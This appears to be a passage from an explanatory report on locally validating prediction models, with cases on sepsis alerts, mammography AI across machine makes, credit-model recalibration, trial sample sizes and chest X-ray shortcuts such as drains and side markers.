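The revised model does much better on timing. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems. When the model was right, it was typically ahead of the doctors by 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan.

Dutta and colleagues got a similar result for cultures and antibiotics, but the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) caution against using such a drop to measure how much the model depends on doctors' suspicions, because excluding later scores also changes which patients and predictions remain.

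All of these hospitals had first fitted the model to their own records. Tuttle and colleagues tested it without that step and still got an AUROC of 0.86, so local fitting is not essential for a good AUROC. But that AUROC is based on one score per stay, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else.

Nurses see more than one score per stay. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing the alert for eight hours after it fired, a common remedy for alert fatigue, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

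Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours. Local training may explain part of the difference. The method probably explains some of it too, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay, which is a harder test.

The range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic gave Wong and colleagues would not have let a hospital predict 24 false alerts for each true one. Epic's practical advice was more valuable, as it suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and left the final choice to local testing. A threshold of 25 caught 62% of cases at the Boston hospitals, while Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%.

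### Two tests in breast screening

Mammography gives clearer evidence about inputs, because the machines are easy to tell apart. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran Google's system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The system caught 54% of the cancers that were found within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower (94% against 95%).

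The team then ran the system silently at 12 sites in London, where two services provide the screening. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old data and the new. The threshold was wrong because the team had set it using data from 2016 and was applying it in 2023.

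There was a sign of this problem in one subgroup result, but not in the headline results. In the old data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. Whether or not newer machines caused the problem in London, a service that owned them had reason to expect too many recalls.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a Swiss study by Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), tested a commercial system from iCAD on 22,673 past mammograms from three makes of machine. The study first used one threshold for all the machines, then the best threshold for each, but this change did not fully correct the differences in performance.

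| Machine | One threshold: flagged | One threshold: cancers caught | Own threshold: flagged | Own threshold: cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

The figures in the last two columns probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure the results. Even so, the system did worst on Philips machines, and Blum and colleagues suggest that clinics may have to stop using it on some devices. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no details, so a clinic with a Philips machine could not have learned this from the public record.

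### Lending in a different economy

A lender that adopts a model from elsewhere faces the same changes. The documented dates of the data used to build the model can serve as a warning. For example, the models in the FinRegLab experiment were built from US credit records from 2009 to 2017, a period with no year of high inflation.

Suppose a lender buys a model built where 5% of borrowers defaulted, and 8% of its own borrowers default (the numbers are invented). If the model still ranks people correctly, the lender can *recalibrate* it by adding a constant to every applicant's log-odds:

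ln(0.08 / 0.92) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.50

An applicant whose predicted risk was 10% now has a risk of about 15.5%. Applicants keep their places in the ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change, but more of them now exceed a fixed risk limit. A lender that needs only this adjustment can calculate it from its own default rate and the one in the documentation.

Checking that the ranking still holds is much harder for a lender than for a hospital, because the lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cutoff and track whether they repay, though this leads to some extra defaults.

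### Judging a new setting

A deployer can start by comparing its own population with the provider's on age, outcome rates, departments, equipment and how often each input is missing. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a more refined comparison that scores each patient's similarity to the development data. Prediction errors rose as similarity fell at every hospital in the study. These scores can help a hospital interpret a disappointing local result. If the model does well on patients who resemble those in the development data, the likely cause is a difference in patient population. If it does badly even on those patients, the hospital should suspect its inputs or its definition of the outcome. The provider would have to help, since the scores depend on its development data.

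Next, the deployer can deliberately change the inputs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) simulates lower radiation doses and thicker image slices to test a model that finds lung nodules on CT scans. The test uses 21 cases, which is enough to reveal a major weakness but not to estimate an error rate, and it suits community hospitals that lack the staff for a larger one. Similarly, a hospital with a slow laboratory could delay the blood results in its past records by six hours and rerun the kidney alert.

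The next step is a silent trial, like the one at Mass General Brigham, because alerts that clinicians see can change the outcomes the hospital is trying to count. Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis model while clinicians were receiving its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, both of which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could help create the cases it is credited with predicting. Sepsis rates did not rise at their sites, which suggests that the effect was small. With the kidney alert, the distortion could go the other way, because a correct alert looks false when a nurse prevents the injury.

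If the trial shows that the model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are inaccurate, the hospital can recalibrate the model or move the threshold, then test the change on patients whose data it did not use to make that change. If the model ranks patients poorly, no threshold will help, and the hospital needs to retrain the model or reject it.

### How many local cases a trial needs

The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it stop, and that depends on how many cases it can collect. To detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁, it needs roughly this many affected patients:

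n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For the kidney alert, with a tested sensitivity of 80%:

| True local sensitivity | Cases needed | Patients needed if 20% are affected | Patients needed if 2% are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 70% | 110 | 550 | 5,500 |
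| 75% | 420 | 2,100 | 21,000 |

With 110 cases, the hospital could decide to stop if the alert catches 81 or fewer. The alert would catch that few only about 6% of the time if sensitivity were still 80%, but more than 80% of the time if sensitivity had dropped to 70%. A hospital with 500 ward patients a month, 2% of them affected, would need 11 months to collect 110 cases. Cases also accumulate slowly in screening. In the Swiss study, the 5,764 mammograms from Philips machines included 35 cancers, so the confidence interval for the 65.7% sensitivity runs from 48% to 81%.

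A hospital can measure the rate of false alerts much sooner than the rate of missed cases, because unaffected patients are plentiful. About 400 of them are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within three percentage points. A small hospital will therefore know within weeks whether there are too many false alerts, but may not know for a year whether the alert misses too many affected patients. Until then, it has to rely on the provider's sensitivity figure or pool its cases with those of similar hospitals.

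After launch, a hospital can immediately track the number of alerts per day and the share of missing inputs. Kelly and colleagues spotted their problem from the recall rate alone. But their recall rate varied a great deal from week to week, so a hospital that reacts to every jump will keep investigating random variation. A sensible rule would be to investigate when the alert rate stays outside its usual range for several weeks, and to switch the model off if a review of cases then confirms that the stopping limit has been reached.

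Wong and colleagues' count leaves out some missed cases because their definition of sepsis includes only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If the model didn't flag a patient with sepsis and the doctors didn't suspect it, the patient is counted as not having it. A hospital can look for such patients by having doctors review a random sample of records without alerts.

### Whether validation can replace explanation

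A hospital that can establish through local testing that a model works might reasonably ask why it also needs explanations. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should shift their emphasis from explanation to validation. They say explanations of complex models are often unreliable, and a poor one can make people trust a wrong output. Validation examines results, which anyone can measure without looking inside the model. They would require testing before and after release, independent auditors and liability for failures, and would accept opaque models that pass the tests.

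They also concede that developers should still provide explanations where the cost is reasonable, and that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy. In their hypothetical example of a flawed credit-scoring system, people who cannot see how the system works cannot find the source of its bias. They leave open how far anyone can validate a system that changes over time.

Their grid, which sorts systems as valid or invalid and as explainable or opaque, is the weak point because validity belongs to a model in a particular setting, as NIST's definition of validation implies. iCAD's system might count as valid on Siemens machines but not on Philips machines, with no change to the software. Even when an opaque model has passed its tests, a new user has little basis for guessing which change of setting will make it fail.

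A new user should test an opaque model again, as defenders of such models can argue, but a local test takes months when cases are rare, and it can give the wrong answer.

### X-ray markers and chest drains

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of well-known published models. The positive images came mostly from scientific publications and the negative ones from a single US hospital. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

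To find out why, the researchers mapped the pixels that influenced the output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect.

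The external test showed that the networks failed elsewhere, the maps suggested a cause, and the swap confirmed it. The maps would have been weak evidence by themselves. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight tubes, wires and annotations as well as diseased lung, and treats this only as a possible sign of a shortcut. A clean map would not prove that a model is sound either, because some of these mapping methods performed poorly when researchers randomised the network.

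More importantly, DeGrave and colleagues point out that an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Neural networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could score well at both partly by recognising men, and its score would fall sharply in a setting where that pattern didn't hold.

Chest drains are an example of a shortcut that many hospitals share. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray strongly suggests that the patient has the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a network had an AUROC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. Testing at a second hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment would probably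 confirm the high overall figure. But the patients who most need the model have a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed, so they have no drain.

This is the same fault as in Epic's first sepsis model, and it may be common in models that use hospital records. Yang and colleagues describe a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published performance of models with the full record. They argue that neither overall accuracy nor external validation shows whether a model's inputs will be available when staff need help. They recommend tracing where each important input comes from, then measuring performance only on predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected the problem.

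That procedure is a form of validation, but it depends on knowing what the model uses. For a model with named inputs, a complete list of them may be enough. For an image model, someone first has to suspect that it relies on the drain, and a map of influential pixels can prompt that suspicion. Explanations are therefore most useful here to the people who design the local test. Once they have split the X-rays into those with and without drains, comparing accuracy on the two groups shows whether the model relies on drains, so nurses and doctors don't need to see a map.

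The split is reliable only if the labels are accurate. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both images and reports, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUROC of 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without. But software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers checked five images by eye, three labelled "no drain" contained one. A hospital that repeats this test should have a radiologist check a sample of the labels before it concludes that the shortcut is gone.
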